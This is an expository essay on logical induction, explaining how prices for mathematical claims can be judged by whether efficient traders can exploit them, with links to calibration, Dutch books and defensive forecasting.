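# Logical induction as calibration against efficient traders

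## Uncertainty about mathematical facts, calibration and betting

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical and logical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced it. The theory treats each probability as a price. If a claim has probability 30%, anyone may buy or sell a share in it for 30 cents, and the share pays 1 dollar if the claim is true. The prices meet the theory's standard if no trader who computes quickly can make unlimited profit from them while risking only a limited sum. Two closely related standards for forecasts are calibration and outcome indistinguishability. Calibration requires stated probabilities to match observed frequencies. Outcome indistinguishability, which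 comes from theoretical computer science, requires that no test in a given class can tell real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random according to the forecasts.

### Logical uncertainty

Someone who has not looked up the 87,653rd digit of pi would probably say there is a 10% chance that it is a 7, since there are ten digits and no reason to favour any of them. Garrabrant and colleagues use this digit to separate two kinds of uncertainty about the output of a known program. If the program's input was set by a coin toss that an onlooker did not see, no amount of thinking will tell the onlooker the output, and they have to look at the coin. If the program instead works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, an onlooker who has not done the calculation can find the output by thinking, without any new observation. This second kind is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what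 follows from facts already known.

Mathematicians are often uncertain whether a mathematical statement is true. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which has a good deal of evidence behind it but no proof. As people work on such a conjecture, they work out more about it, but whether it is true does not change.

The 10% violates ordinary probability theory, which requires that Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) whenever A implies B. This is because B can be true with or without A, so Pr(B) equals Pr(A) plus the probability that B is true and A is false. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then the claim is a theorem of arithmetic, and a theorem follows from any premise, including 1+1=2. A reasoner who obeys the rule must therefore be at least as sure of the claim as of 1+1=2, and so must give it probability 1. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applies to the negation of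 the claim, so the claim must get probability 0. The rule therefore permits only 0 or 1, and choosing the right one requires knowing the digit.

Philosophers call a reasoner logically omniscient if they are certain of every logical truth. This standard seems far too strict for people. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) gives the example of a first-year student who has just learned truth tables and has to check Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p. A student who starts out unsure and grows more confident with each of the table's four rows is surely reasoning well, yet the rules of probability require the student to be certain before starting.

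### The Dutch book argument

One could respond by dropping the rules, but people have kept them because of an argument about betting. The argument goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing, and the statistician Bruno de Finetti. It starts by treating a probability as the price at which the reasoner will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the claim is true. A Dutch book is a set of such bets, each fair by the reasoner's own prices, that together lose the reasoner money whatever happens.

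Suppose the reasoner prices "the digit is even" at 60 cents and "the digit is odd" at 50 cents. A bookie sells the reasoner both tickets for 1.10 dollars. Exactly one of them will pay a dollar, so the reasoner is sure to lose 10 cents. Or suppose the digit is 7 and the reasoner prices that claim at 10 cents. The bookie buys the ticket for 10 cents and collects a dollar, so the reasoner loses 90 cents. This loss is also certain, because the claim is a theorem and cannot turn out false.

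Any prices that break the axioms of probability allow such a book, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out case by case. R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, that prices which obey the axioms do not allow one, at least for finite sets of bets. Critics of the argument point out that a reasoner can refuse to bet, that a clever bookie may never appear, and that the same faulty prices would give the reasoner a sure gain if the bets ran the other way. These objections matter if the aim is to show that incoherent people are irrational, but they matter less for logical induction, where by definition every trader can bet at the stated prices and choose whether to buy or sell.

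The reasoner could have spotted the fault in the first pair of prices without knowing anything about pi, but avoiding the second loss required knowing the digit. As Garrabrant and colleagues note, a bookie needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks to make a Dutch book, so a reasoner who is safe from every bookie must know every logical fact. Even with more computation, a computer could not know them all, since no general procedure exists for deciding whether a given sentence is a logical truth.

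### Early attempts to ask for less

Several authors tried to keep the betting argument without assuming logical omniscience. I. J. Good, a British statistician, proposed in 1950 to judge a person's probabilities relative to what that person knows of logic. The philosopher Ian Hacking worked out a version in 1967 in which a sentence is "personally possible" for someone who does not know it to be false, and the rules of probability apply only to what is personally possible. A person must give probability 1 to what they know, and must treat the probabilities of two claims as additive only if they know that the claims exclude each other. Someone who knows p, and knows that p implies q, does not count as knowing q until they have put the two together. The bookie in this version of the betting argument knows no more than the person does.

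In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Garber took a different approach in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*. He wanted to explain how Einstein could gain confidence in general relativity in 1915 from an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for over half a century. The natural answer is that Einstein learned that the theory entails the oddity, but a logically omniscient reasoner can never learn such a thing. Garber treats "theory T entails fact E" as a single unanalysed sentence in a small language made for the problem. The possible worlds are all the ways of assigning true or false to the basic sentences of that language. The entailment fails in some of those worlds, so it can have a probability between 0 and 1 without exposing anyone to a sure loss. To make the sentence behave like an entailment, Garber adds the condition that anyone certain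 of both A and "A entails B" must be certain of B. He proves that this condition still allows doubt about practically every entailment in the language.

Ellery Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, objected in 1990 that Garber asks both too much and too little of a reasoner, and that Hacking asks too little. Garber's reasoner must be certain of every truth-table tautology in the small language, even one that would take pages to write down, but may doubt "everything that is F is F", because that sentence is an unanalysed whole in that language. Hacking's reasoner passes if it is unaware of any inconsistency, provided the bookie knows only what the reasoner knows. Eells concluded that whether a reasoner must recognise a logical fact should depend on the fact's complexity, but he did not construct a measure of complexity that would decide this.

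Pettigrew has since defended Hacking. On this view, the Dutch book argument depends on which worlds count in deciding whether a loss is sure, and the fair choice is the worlds the person has not yet ruled out. Learning a theorem then rules out worlds, just as learning an observation does.

This seems right as an account of when people deserve criticism. It allows uncertainty before a proof but gives little help in deciding how much is reasonable. On Hacking's terms or Garber's, someone who has ruled out nothing about the 10^100th digit of pi may be 99% sure that it is a 7.

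### Calibration

A familiar way to judge a probability is to check the forecaster's record. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the claims it assigns probability p, about a fraction p are true.

Suppose a forecaster who has not looked up the digits of pi gives a 10% probability that the digit is a 7 for each of the 11th to 20th decimal places. Those digits are 8979323846, with one 7 among the ten, so the forecaster is exactly calibrated on this run. The first ten decimal places, 1415926535, contain no 7, so the same forecasts there would have looked slightly too high. Because short runs can differ like this, calibration should be required over long runs.

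Calibration is also a weak requirement. Consider a program that prints 1 on every odd input and 0 on every even input, and the ten claims "the program prints 1 on input n" for n from 1 to 10. A forecaster who says 50% every time has learned nothing about the pattern but is perfectly calibrated, since five of the ten claims are true. A second forecaster has partly noticed the pattern and says 80% on odd inputs and 20% on even ones. These forecasts are much more useful, but they fail the calibration check because all the claims at 80% are true and all the claims at 20% are false.

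The remedy is to check the forecaster on selected predictions as well as on all of them. Such a check uses a weighting: a rule that assigns each prediction a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means "count this one fully" and 0 means "ignore it". The rule may look at the claim, the forecast and anything already known, but it has to fix the weight before the answer arrives. (A rule that could see the answers would pick out the claims that came true and find fault with almost anyone.) Write pᵢ for the forecast on claim i, wᵢ for its weight, and tᵢ for the truth, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The bias after n claims is the weighted average of forecast minus truth:

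bias = [w₁(p₁ − t₁) + … + wₙ(pₙ − tₙ)] / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

Ordinary calibration is the special case in which the weighting selects the claims whose forecast was about p. With the program above, a weighting that selects the odd inputs reveals the bias of a constant 50% forecast. On those inputs, the average forecast is 0.5 and the average truth value is 1, so the bias is −0.5.

### Bias as a profitable bet

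This is where calibration and betting meet. Let a trader buy wᵢ shares of claim i at the price pᵢ. Each share costs pᵢ and pays tᵢ, so the trader's profit after n claims is

w₁(t₁ − p₁) + … + wₙ(tₙ − pₙ)

which is the bias with its sign reversed, multiplied by the total weight. A trader who buys one share on each odd input of the program makes 50 cents a time, or 2.50 dollars over the ten claims and 250 dollars over a thousand. If the forecasts run too high on the selected claims, the trader sells instead of buying. So if the bias on some weighting stays beyond a margin ε in one direction, and the weighting keeps selecting claims, the trader earns at least ε per share and the profit grows without limit.

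The converse also holds. Suppose a betting rule trades at most one share per claim and earns on average at least ε per share. Then either its purchases or its sales earn at least ε per share on average, and weighting the predictions by the sizes of those trades gives a bias of at least ε. Predictions therefore have a persistent bias exactly when some betting rule can make a steady profit against them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) motivates its theory with a similar argument: if the prices fail to reflect a pattern that a quick method can find, a trader can use the pattern to make money.

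For this to work, the bias has to keep the same direction long enough for the trader to know whether to buy or sell. The trader's losses must be bounded, and the size of each bet must vary continuously with the price. The calculation above also assumes that the answers become known, which for mathematical claims may take a very long time or never happen.

### Polynomial time and the reasoner's own computations

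The standard depends on which weightings it allows. If it allows every computable rule, one of them calculates the digit of pi and buys only when it is a 7. A forecaster who prices the 7 at 10% loses 90 cents on each of those trades, so the standard again requires omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore allow only traders that can be computed efficiently.

Traders are restricted to polynomial time. The reasoner publishes prices once a day, and the number of steps a trader's rule takes for day n must stay within a fixed polynomial in n, such as n³ or 1,000n⁵. On day 100, n³ is a million steps, while a rule that needed 2ⁿ steps would take about 10^30, more than any existing computer could finish. Computer scientists commonly use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible", and the 2017 paper notes that this choice is not crucial to the definition.

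For pi, this means that the digit's position has to grow much faster than the number of days. A program can compute the nth digit in time polynomial in n, so if the claim for day n concerns the nth digit, a permitted trader can compute the answer. If it concerns the 2ⁿth digit, the known methods take far too long. Assuming that no shortcut exists and that no quick rule does better than guessing, traders can't profit from a price of 10%. Eells wanted to draw the line according to the complexity of the logical fact, but logical induction draws it according to the complexity of the bookie's strategy, which is easier to define.

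A reasoner that is itself a program can also be uncertain about its own outputs. An embedded reasoner is part of the world it reasons about, so its own computations and forecasts are among the facts it has to predict. Suppose someone asks it on day 100 whether its price for a certain sentence will be above 50 cents on day 1,000. Its code is fixed, so the answer is as settled as a digit of pi. But the reasoner cannot find out by running its code forward, since that would take all the computing it will do between those days, so it has to give a probability. Some claims concern the price the reasoner is about to set, such as the claim that today's price for this very claim is below 50 cents. That claim is true if the reasoner sets the price at 40 cents and false if it sets the price at 60 cents.

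## Defensive forecasting against a continuous bettor

No price is accurate for a claim that its own price today is below 50 cents, and statisticians ran into the same problem with weather forecasts in the 1980s. Philip Dawid showed in 1982 that a forecaster who follows the rules of probability is certain that their own forecasts will turn out calibrated. He doubted, but did not rule out, that some such forecaster would be calibrated on every possible sequence of weather. Oakes proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) that no such forecaster exists.

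Oakes's proof uses weather that depends on the forecast. If the forecast chance of rain, x, is at most ½, it rains with probability x + ½, and if x is higher, it rains with probability 1 − x. It then rains on about 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 70%. No forecast equals the resulting chance of rain.

In a comment on Oakes's paper, Dawid gave a deterministic version in which the outcome is 1 exactly when the forecast is below one half. Every forecast then misses by at least 0.5. A bettor who buys a share whenever the price is below 50 cents, and sells one otherwise, earns at least 50 cents a day. Anyone who can run the forecaster's rule can predict this sequence perfectly.

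One solution is to draw each forecast at random from a chosen distribution. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that this brings forecasts and frequencies as close together as one likes on any sequence. But the draw must stay secret until the outcome is settled, because an opponent who sees it can go back to using Dawid's rule, as Foster and Hart (2022) point out in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*. Randomness is therefore a poor fit for logical induction, where the prices are public and some of the claims are about the prices.

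The other solution is to restrict the bettor. Dawid's bettor buys a full share at 49.99 cents and sells a full share at 50 cents. If the size of the bet has to change continuously with the price, the bettor cannot jump from buying to selling.

### The protocol and its proof

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, describe forecasting as a game. Each round has four steps:

1. The bettor announces a stake S(p), a continuous function that gives the number of shares to buy at each possible price p between 0 and 1. A negative number means selling.
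2. The forecaster announces p.
3. An opponent, who has seen everything so far, announces the outcome y, which is 0 or 1.
4. The bettor gains S(p)(y − p).

The bettor may announce a new function every round, and the opponent may choose outcomes to hurt the forecaster. The theorem states that the forecaster can still choose every p so that the bettor's capital never grows.

To see why, consider the two possible gains. If y = 1 the bettor gains S(p)(1 − p), and if y = 0 the bettor gains −S(p)p. At any price strictly between 0 and 1, these have opposite signs unless S(p) is zero. So the forecaster should look for a price at which the bettor doesn't want to trade, and use the ends of the range if there is none. There are three cases:

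- If S(1) ≥ 0, the bettor is willing to buy (or does nothing) even at a price of 1. The forecaster says p = 1. The bettor gains nothing if y = 1 and loses S(1) if y = 0.
- If S(0) ≤ 0, the bettor is willing to sell (or does nothing) even at a price of 0. The forecaster says p = 0. The bettor gains nothing if y = 0, and gains S(0), which is zero or negative, if y = 1.
- Otherwise S(0) > 0 and S(1) < 0. A continuous function that is positive at one end of an interval and negative at the other must be zero somewhere in between, by the intermediate value theorem. The forecaster picks such a point, and the bettor's gain is zero for both outcomes.

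Dawid's bettor falls under the third case, with a stake of +1 at price 0 and −1 at price 1, but its stake jumps from one to the other without passing through zero. If the bettor instead moves smoothly from buying at 49 cents to selling at 51, it makes no trade at some price in between.

The proof also gives a method for finding the price, which Perdomo and Recht (2025) write as a short algorithm in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*. The algorithm checks both ends of the price interval, then repeatedly halves it, keeping the half in which the stake changes sign. Ten halvings narrow the price to within a thousandth. The stake at the chosen price need only be close to zero, provided the remaining error shrinks fast enough over the rounds.

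Vovk (2006), in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, justifies the restriction to continuous stakes by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer's principle that computable functions are always continuous. A program that receives a price as a decimal expansion can read only finitely many digits before it answers, so it cannot always tell a price of exactly one half from one just below. Vovk calls both randomness and continuity "cheats", and traces the use of continuity to Leonid Levin's work in 1976.

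### Two bettors at once

The forecaster can face several bettors by treating them as one. Suppose one bettor believes the probability is 60% and stakes S₁(p) = 0.6 − p, buying below 60 cents and selling above. Another believes it is 30% and trades twice as heavily, with S₂(p) = 2(0.3 − p). Their combined stake is

S₁(p) + S₂(p) = 1.2 − 3p

which is zero at p = 0.4. At that price the bettor who believes 60% buys 0.2 shares and the bettor who believes 30% sells 0.2 shares, so the two trades cancel. If the outcome is 1, the buyer gains 0.2 × 0.6 = 12 cents and the seller loses 12 cents. If it is 0, the buyer loses 0.2 × 0.4 = 8 cents and the seller gains 8 cents. Either way the forecaster pays nothing.

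So the theorem prevents the bettors from winning as a group, though a particular bettor can still win. If nobody can go into debt, this also limits how much each bettor can win. For example, if ten bettors start with a dollar each, the group never holds more than ten dollars, so no single bettor does either.

The forecaster learns through changes in the bettors' capital. Suppose the two bettors start with 1 dollar and 2 dollars, and each stakes their capital times the difference between their belief and the price. The first price is again 40 cents, the average of the two beliefs weighted by capital. If the outcome is 1, the capitals become 1.12 and 1.88 dollars, and the next price is about 41 cents. If it is 0, they become 0.92 and 2.08 dollars, and the next price is about 39 cents. Bettors who have been right gain influence over later prices, though the forecaster has no theory about what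 causes the outcomes.

### From betting to calibration

A bettor who only checks whether forecasts are too low or too high on average is easy to satisfy and leads to bad forecasts. Vovk notes that a forecaster can say ½ on the first day and then repeat the previous outcome every day after that. The sum of the errors then never exceeds ½ in either direction. Against Dawid's opponent, this forecaster says ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, while the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The average forecast is close to the average outcome, even though every forecast after the first is as wrong as it could be.

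Calibration requires more, because the forecasts near each particular value have to match the frequencies. Vovk and colleagues therefore use bettors who stake only when the forecast is near a given value. For the value 0.3, take a function I(p) that is 1 at p = 0.3, falls in a straight line to 0 at 0.25 and 0.35, and is 0 everywhere else. The bettor stakes a small fraction ε of their current capital K, scaled by this function:

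S(p) = ε · I(p) · K

Each round multiplies the bettor's capital by 1 + ε · I(p)(y − p). With ε at most ½, this factor is at least ½, so the bettor never goes into debt. If forecasts near 0.3 keep turning out too low, the capital grows exponentially.

Now suppose the capital starts at 1 and never exceeds some number C. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 + t) ≥ t − t² when t is between −½ and ½, gives

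ε · Σ I(pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ) − ε² · Σ I(pᵢ) ≤ ln C

Write W for the total weight Σ I(pᵢ), which is roughly the number of forecasts near 0.3. Dividing by εW gives

Σ I(pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ) / W ≤ ln C / (εW) + ε

The left side is the negative of the bias under this weighting. As forecasts near 0.3 accumulate, W grows and the first term on the right goes to zero, so in the long run these forecasts are too low by at most ε on average. A second bettor who sells wherever this one buys gives the same bound on how much too high they can be.

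Placing such a pair at 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1 covers every value. This makes 42 bettors, each starting with a dollar. Together they never hold more than 42 dollars, so C = 42 and ln C is about 3.74. With ε = 0.05, once the forecasts near 0.3 have a total weight of 1,500, their bias is at most about 0.10, and it eventually falls to 0.05 or less. Adding bettors with smaller and smaller values of ε brings the limit down to zero.

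The stakes may also depend on facts known before the forecast. For the program that prints 1 on odd inputs and 0 on even ones, suppose we add a buyer and a seller who trade only on odd inputs, each staking a tenth of their capital whatever the price. If they start with a dollar each, their stakes cancel on the first odd input, and the forecaster may say 50%. The outcome is 1, which leaves the buyer with 1.05 dollars and the seller with 95 cents. On the next odd input their combined stake is positive at every price, so, if no one else is trading, the forecaster says 100% on that input and every later odd one. The forecaster learns a pattern if some bettor looks for it, but may not learn it otherwise.

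Vovk and colleagues also simplified the method so that it does not have to keep track of each bettor. Letting ε shrink towards zero and placing the bettors densely turns the combined stake into a sum over past errors:

S(p) = Σ K(p, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ)

Here K(p, pᵢ) is a bell-shaped function that is largest when the old forecast pᵢ is close to p. The forecaster looks for a price at which past errors on similar forecasts balance. They tested this on 1,000 simulated fair coin tosses, and its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which forecasts roughly the share of 1s so far. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The new method's forecasts fell fairly quickly after the first change, whereas Laplace's rule, by its formula, still forecasts about 25% when the zeros end. After the second change the new method's forecasts rose again, but paused around 50%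 on the way.

### Weak calibration

A year earlier, Kakade and Foster (2004), in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, had reached a similar result by a different proof. They call a forecaster weakly calibrated if, for every sequence of outcomes and every weighting w in a certain class,

(1/T) · Σ w(pₜ)(yₜ − pₜ) → 0

as the number of rounds T grows. The class contains all functions from forecasts to numbers between 0 and 1 that are Lipschitz continuous, which means that there is a limit on how steep they are. Ordinary calibration uses weightings that jump from 0 to 1 at the edges of an interval. Kakade and Foster proved that a forecaster who uses no randomness can be weakly calibrated on every sequence.

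The weak calibration error divides by the number of rounds, whereas the bias divides by the total weight. If a weighting selects 1,000 predictions out of a million, the weak calibration error will be at most 0.001 even if the forecaster is wrong on all of them. Logical induction needs a bound on the bias itself, which the capital argument of Vovk and colleagues provides even for sparse weightings, as long as their total weight keeps growing.

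Vovk and colleagues show that when a weakly calibrated forecaster faces Dawid's opponent, arbitrarily narrow bettors around every value drive the forecasts towards 0.5. The forecast might be 0.4999 on one day, when the outcome is 1, and 0.5001 on the next, when the outcome is 0. No continuous weighting can separate the two kinds of day for long, and over all the days with forecasts near 0.5, about half the outcomes are 1. But someone who can read the forecasts to unlimited precision can still see that every forecast just below 0.5 was followed by a 1.

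This limitation seems minor for most uses of a forecast. Foster and Hart give the example of a traveller who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 70%. When the forecast is very close to 70%, the two choices are about equally good, so the traveller loses almost nothing by switching gradually from one to the other. Someone who acts this way needs only continuous calibration. The limitation matters more to someone who wants to predict Dawid's sequence, since 50% is a poor forecast for anyone who knows the rule.

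Randomly rounding the forecasts gives approximately ordinary calibration. In Kakade and Foster's example, an observer who hears a forecast of 0.8606 privately uses 0.87 with probability 0.06 and 0.86 otherwise. Near a boundary, random rounding turns the jump in the weighting into a continuous slope, which a weakly calibrated forecaster can handle. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, showed that the randomised method can be derived in general from the continuous one by smoothing the bettor's jumps. Perdomo and Recht calculate that, with a suitable grid for the rounding, the total calibration error over T rounds is of order T^(2/3), so the average error shrinks like 1/T^(1/3).

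### Assumptions that logical claims break

Defensive forecasting requires no assumptions about how outcomes arise, but its protocol makes assumptions about how questions arrive, and mathematical claims violate three of them.

The protocol poses one question at a time, so the proof needs only a single price, found where a single function crosses zero. *Predictions as statements and decisions* gives a version with more than two possible outcomes, but still one forecast per round. In logical induction, the reasoner prices many sentences on the same day, and a trader's order for one sentence may depend on the prices of others. Adjusting one price to stop trade in that sentence can restart trade in another, so the reasoner has to find all the prices together, which requires a fixed-point theorem in many dimensions.

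The protocol also reveals each answer before the next question. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016) notes that most work on online learning, in which a program learns from a stream of cases, assumes immediate feedback. Kusum's *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) uses the same kind of capital argument to prove a calibration result for an idealised predictor, which also learns every outcome before its next prediction. The reasoner that Garrabrant and colleagues describe instead learns its answers from a deductive process that produces theorems slowly.

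Delay does not affect the basic theorem, since the group's gain on each question is at most zero whichever way the answer goes, but it does affect the step from the group to the individual. A bettor who stakes a fraction of their capital has to know what that capital is, and with unsettled bets they don't. They can stay out of debt by counting every open purchase as a loss, but then they may run out of money before any bet settles. A bettor who starts with a dollar and buys 0.05 shares a day at 50 cents each spends 2.5 cents a day, so after 40 days without an answer they have to stop, even if every purchase was a good one.

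Finally, the protocol treats the outcomes as unrelated, so the opponent may choose either answer to any question. But logical claims constrain one another. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a program run on the input 7. The claims that it outputs 0 and that it outputs 1 cannot both be true, so if the reasoner prices both at 60 cents, a trader can make a Dutch book by selling one share of each, before anyone has run the program.

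## The logical induction criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues deal with all three problems in one definition. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A logical inductor is a market that satisfies the criterion. Every term here has an exact meaning, but "exploits" matters most because its definition determines how to value bets that may never pay out.

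### Prices and proofs

The sentences come from a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The language has the connectives "not", "and", "or" and "implies", and it can express claims about computer programs. These claims are quick to write even when they are slow to check. For example, the sentence "program f outputs 0 on input 7" contains the code of f and can be written without running f.

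A market is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, …, one per day. Pₙ(A), the price of sentence A on day n, is a rational number between 0 and 1. Every sentence has a price every day, but in the market that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, only finitely many prices are nonzero on any given day. They picture a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day, which the reasoner fills in one column at a time. The written prices distinguish what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out with more effort. For example, most people know that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they have to count if the sum has fourteen 1s.

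A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, each containing the one before. In the paper's standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A deductive process can also be pictured as a public database to which mathematicians keep adding machine-checked proofs.

The criterion excludes a reasoner that copies the deductive process, pricing every sentence at 0 until its proof arrives and at 1 from then on. This reasoner would eventually be right about every theorem, but a trader who can recognise some theorems before their proofs arrive could collect shares in them for nothing.

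### Plausible worlds

A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and respects the connectives, so that, for example, "A and B" is true exactly when A and B are both true.

This is a much weaker condition than logical consistency. A sentence that begins with "for all" or "there exists" counts as an unanalysed whole, much as "T entails E" did for Garber. On the first day, a plausible world may therefore make "the digit is a 7" and "the digit is a 3" both true. Such worlds stop being plausible on the day the process proves that the two claims exclude each other. No plausible world makes "the digit is a 7" and "it is not the case that the digit is a 7" both true, because the rules for the connective "not" forbid it.

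A computer can check the weak condition. Given finitely many sentences, it can list the possible truth assignments and see which ones fit the connectives and Dₙ. There is no general way to check whether a world agrees with every theorem, including those not yet proved. If the process eventually proves all the theorems of a theory, the worlds that remain plausible forever are exactly the ones consistent with that theory.

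### Orders and cash

Suppose that A costs 40 cents and B costs 30 cents, and a trader buys 3 shares of A and sells 2 shares of B. The purchase costs 1.20 dollars and the sale brings in 60 cents, so the trader pays 60 cents in all. Garrabrant and colleagues write the whole transaction as

−0.6 + 3A − 2B

The first number is the cash term. An order's value in a given world comes from replacing each sentence by 1 if it is true there and by 0 if it is false. This order is worth 0.40 dollars if both sentences are true, 2.40 if only A is, −2.60 if only B is, and −0.60 if neither is. Replacing the sentences by their prices instead gives −0.6 + 1.2 − 0.6 = 0. The total is zero for every order because the cash term is minus the net cost of the shares at those prices. A trader's holdings after n days are the sum of all its orders so far, including cash.

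In another of the paper's examples, the market prices "1+1=2" at 90 cents, "1+1≠2" at 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. A trader buys 4 shares of the first sentence, sells 3 of the second and sells 1 of the third, at a net cost of $2.47. Once the process has proved that 1+1=2, the shares of the first are worth $4 and the trader owes nothing on the shares of the second. The trader is then 53 cents ahead if Goldbach's conjecture is true and $1.53 ahead if it is false.

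### Orders that depend on the prices

A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. Each strategy sets the number of shares of each sentence with a formula that may contain prices from that day and earlier days. For instance, a strategy might buy max(0, P₆(A) − P₇(B)) shares of some sentence. If A cost 50 cents on day 6 and B costs 20 cents on day 7, the strategy buys 0.3 shares.

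The permitted formulas combine prices and rational numbers by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two values, and the operation 1/max(1, x). This last operation allows division without ever dividing by zero. All of these operations are continuous, so every order varies continuously with the prices. They are still flexible enough to imitate a threshold. If p is the price of a sentence, the formula

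min(1, max(−1, 50 − 100p))

buys a full share at any price below 49 cents, sells a full share above 51, and passes smoothly from one to the other in between. (The smaller of two values is the larger of their negatives with the sign reversed.)

Without the continuity rule, a trader could act like Dawid's bettor on the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents", buying when the price is below 50 cents and selling otherwise, and would profit at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the rule as meaning that traders see prices only to finite precision.

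A trader is efficiently computable if a program can take the number of the day and write out that day's formula in time polynomial in that number. The program does not have to calculate any prices, since the formula refers to them by name, so a fast trader can react to prices that took the reasoner a very long time to compute. But a trader whose trades depend on whether the deductive process has settled a claim has to run that process, and may get the answer late.

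### Exploitation

To assess a trader on day n, take the sum of all orders so far and work out its value in each world that is plausible on that day. Doing this for every day gives the set

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W is plausible on day n }

where Tᵢ is the order on day i and W(…) is the value of the holdings in world W. The trader exploits the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound. Garrabrant and colleagues put it loosely in their 2017 paper: the possible values of the holdings become unboundedly high over time without becoming unboundedly low.

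The paper's first example is a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader who buys one share a day. Suppose the proof arrives on day 10. By day 9 the trader has paid 4.50 dollars, and in some plausible worlds the shares are worthless, a loss of 4.50 dollars. On day 10 the proof rules out those worlds. The trader's ten shares cost 5 dollars and are worth 10 dollars in every remaining plausible world, a gain of 5 dollars, which grows to 50 dollars by day 100. The trader exploits the market because its losses never exceed 4.50 dollars and its gains have no upper limit.

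In the second example, no share ever pays out. Let A and B be two sentences that Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute, although it can prove "A or B". The trader buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents and 10 shares of B at 30 cents, which gives the holdings

−5 + 10A + 10B

At first there are plausible worlds in which A and B are both false and the trader is 5 dollars down. Once the process proves "A or B", at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so the trader is at least 5 dollars up, and 15 dollars up if both are true. A trader who could keep buying at these prices would exploit the market even if no one could settle any of the sentences it held shares in.

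The third example involves no waiting at all. The trader compares A with its double negation, "not not A", on day 5:

[P₅(not not A) − P₅(A)] × (A − P₅(A)) + [P₅(A) − P₅(not not A)] × (not not A − P₅(not not A))

The term (A − P₅(A)) means buying one share of A at today's price, and the bracket in front of it gives the number of shares. Suppose A costs 40 cents and "not not A" costs 50. The trader buys a tenth of a share of A for 4 cents, sells a tenth of a share of "not not A" for 5 cents, and keeps the remaining cent. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the payout from A always equals what the trader owes on "not not A", and the trader doesn't need to know what A is about.

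If the gap between the two prices is δ, this strategy earns δ² dollars without risk. Suppose it runs every day and the gap on day n is 1/n. The total gain, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., stays below $1.65, so this trader does not exploit the market. But a trader who multiplies the day-n order by n earns 1/n on day n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit. The criterion therefore forbids some errors that shrink to zero, if they shrink too slowly.

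### Why plausible worlds set the value

A simpler rule would count only money in hand, with each share paying a dollar when the process proves its sentence. The trader in the second example would then earn nothing, although the prices are clearly wrong. The rule would also ignore debts. A trader could sell a share of an undecidable sentence for 40 cents every day and never have to pay out. This would count as exploiting the market even if 40 cents was a sensible price. Valuing the trader's holdings in plausible worlds includes the debt, because in some of them the sentence is true and the trader loses 60 cents on each share.

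Using the market's current prices to value the holdings would not work either, because those prices are the thing under test.

Valuing a trader's holdings by worlds also counts profits from resale. A trader who buys a share at 40 cents and later sells it at 60 has 20 cents and no shares, a gain of 20 cents in every world, whether or not a proof is ever found.

### Why losses must be bounded

If traders could risk any amount, for every market there would be a trader that beats it. Suppose one trader buys a share of an undecidable sentence every day and another sells one. If the day's price is p, the buyer gains 1 − p in worlds where the sentence is true, and the seller gains p in worlds where it is false. These gains add up to a dollar a day, so at least one of the two grows without limit. But neither trader has found a mistake in the prices. At a steady price of 50 cents, the buyer also loses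 50 cents a day in worlds where the sentence is false, and the seller loses the same in worlds where it is true. Neither therefore exploits the market once a trader's net worth must be bounded below.

The bound also means that traders must allow for delays in proof. Suppose a trader can quickly generate a sequence of theorems, the process proves the kth on day 10k, and the market prices the kth at 50 cents on day k. If the trader buys the kth theorem on day k, then by day 100 it holds 10 proved theorems and 90 unproved ones. The proved ones have gained 5 dollars, but in the worst plausible world the others have lost 45. Its worst-case net worth keeps falling by about 40 cents a day, so the trader does not exploit the market, even though every theorem it buys will eventually be worth a dollar.

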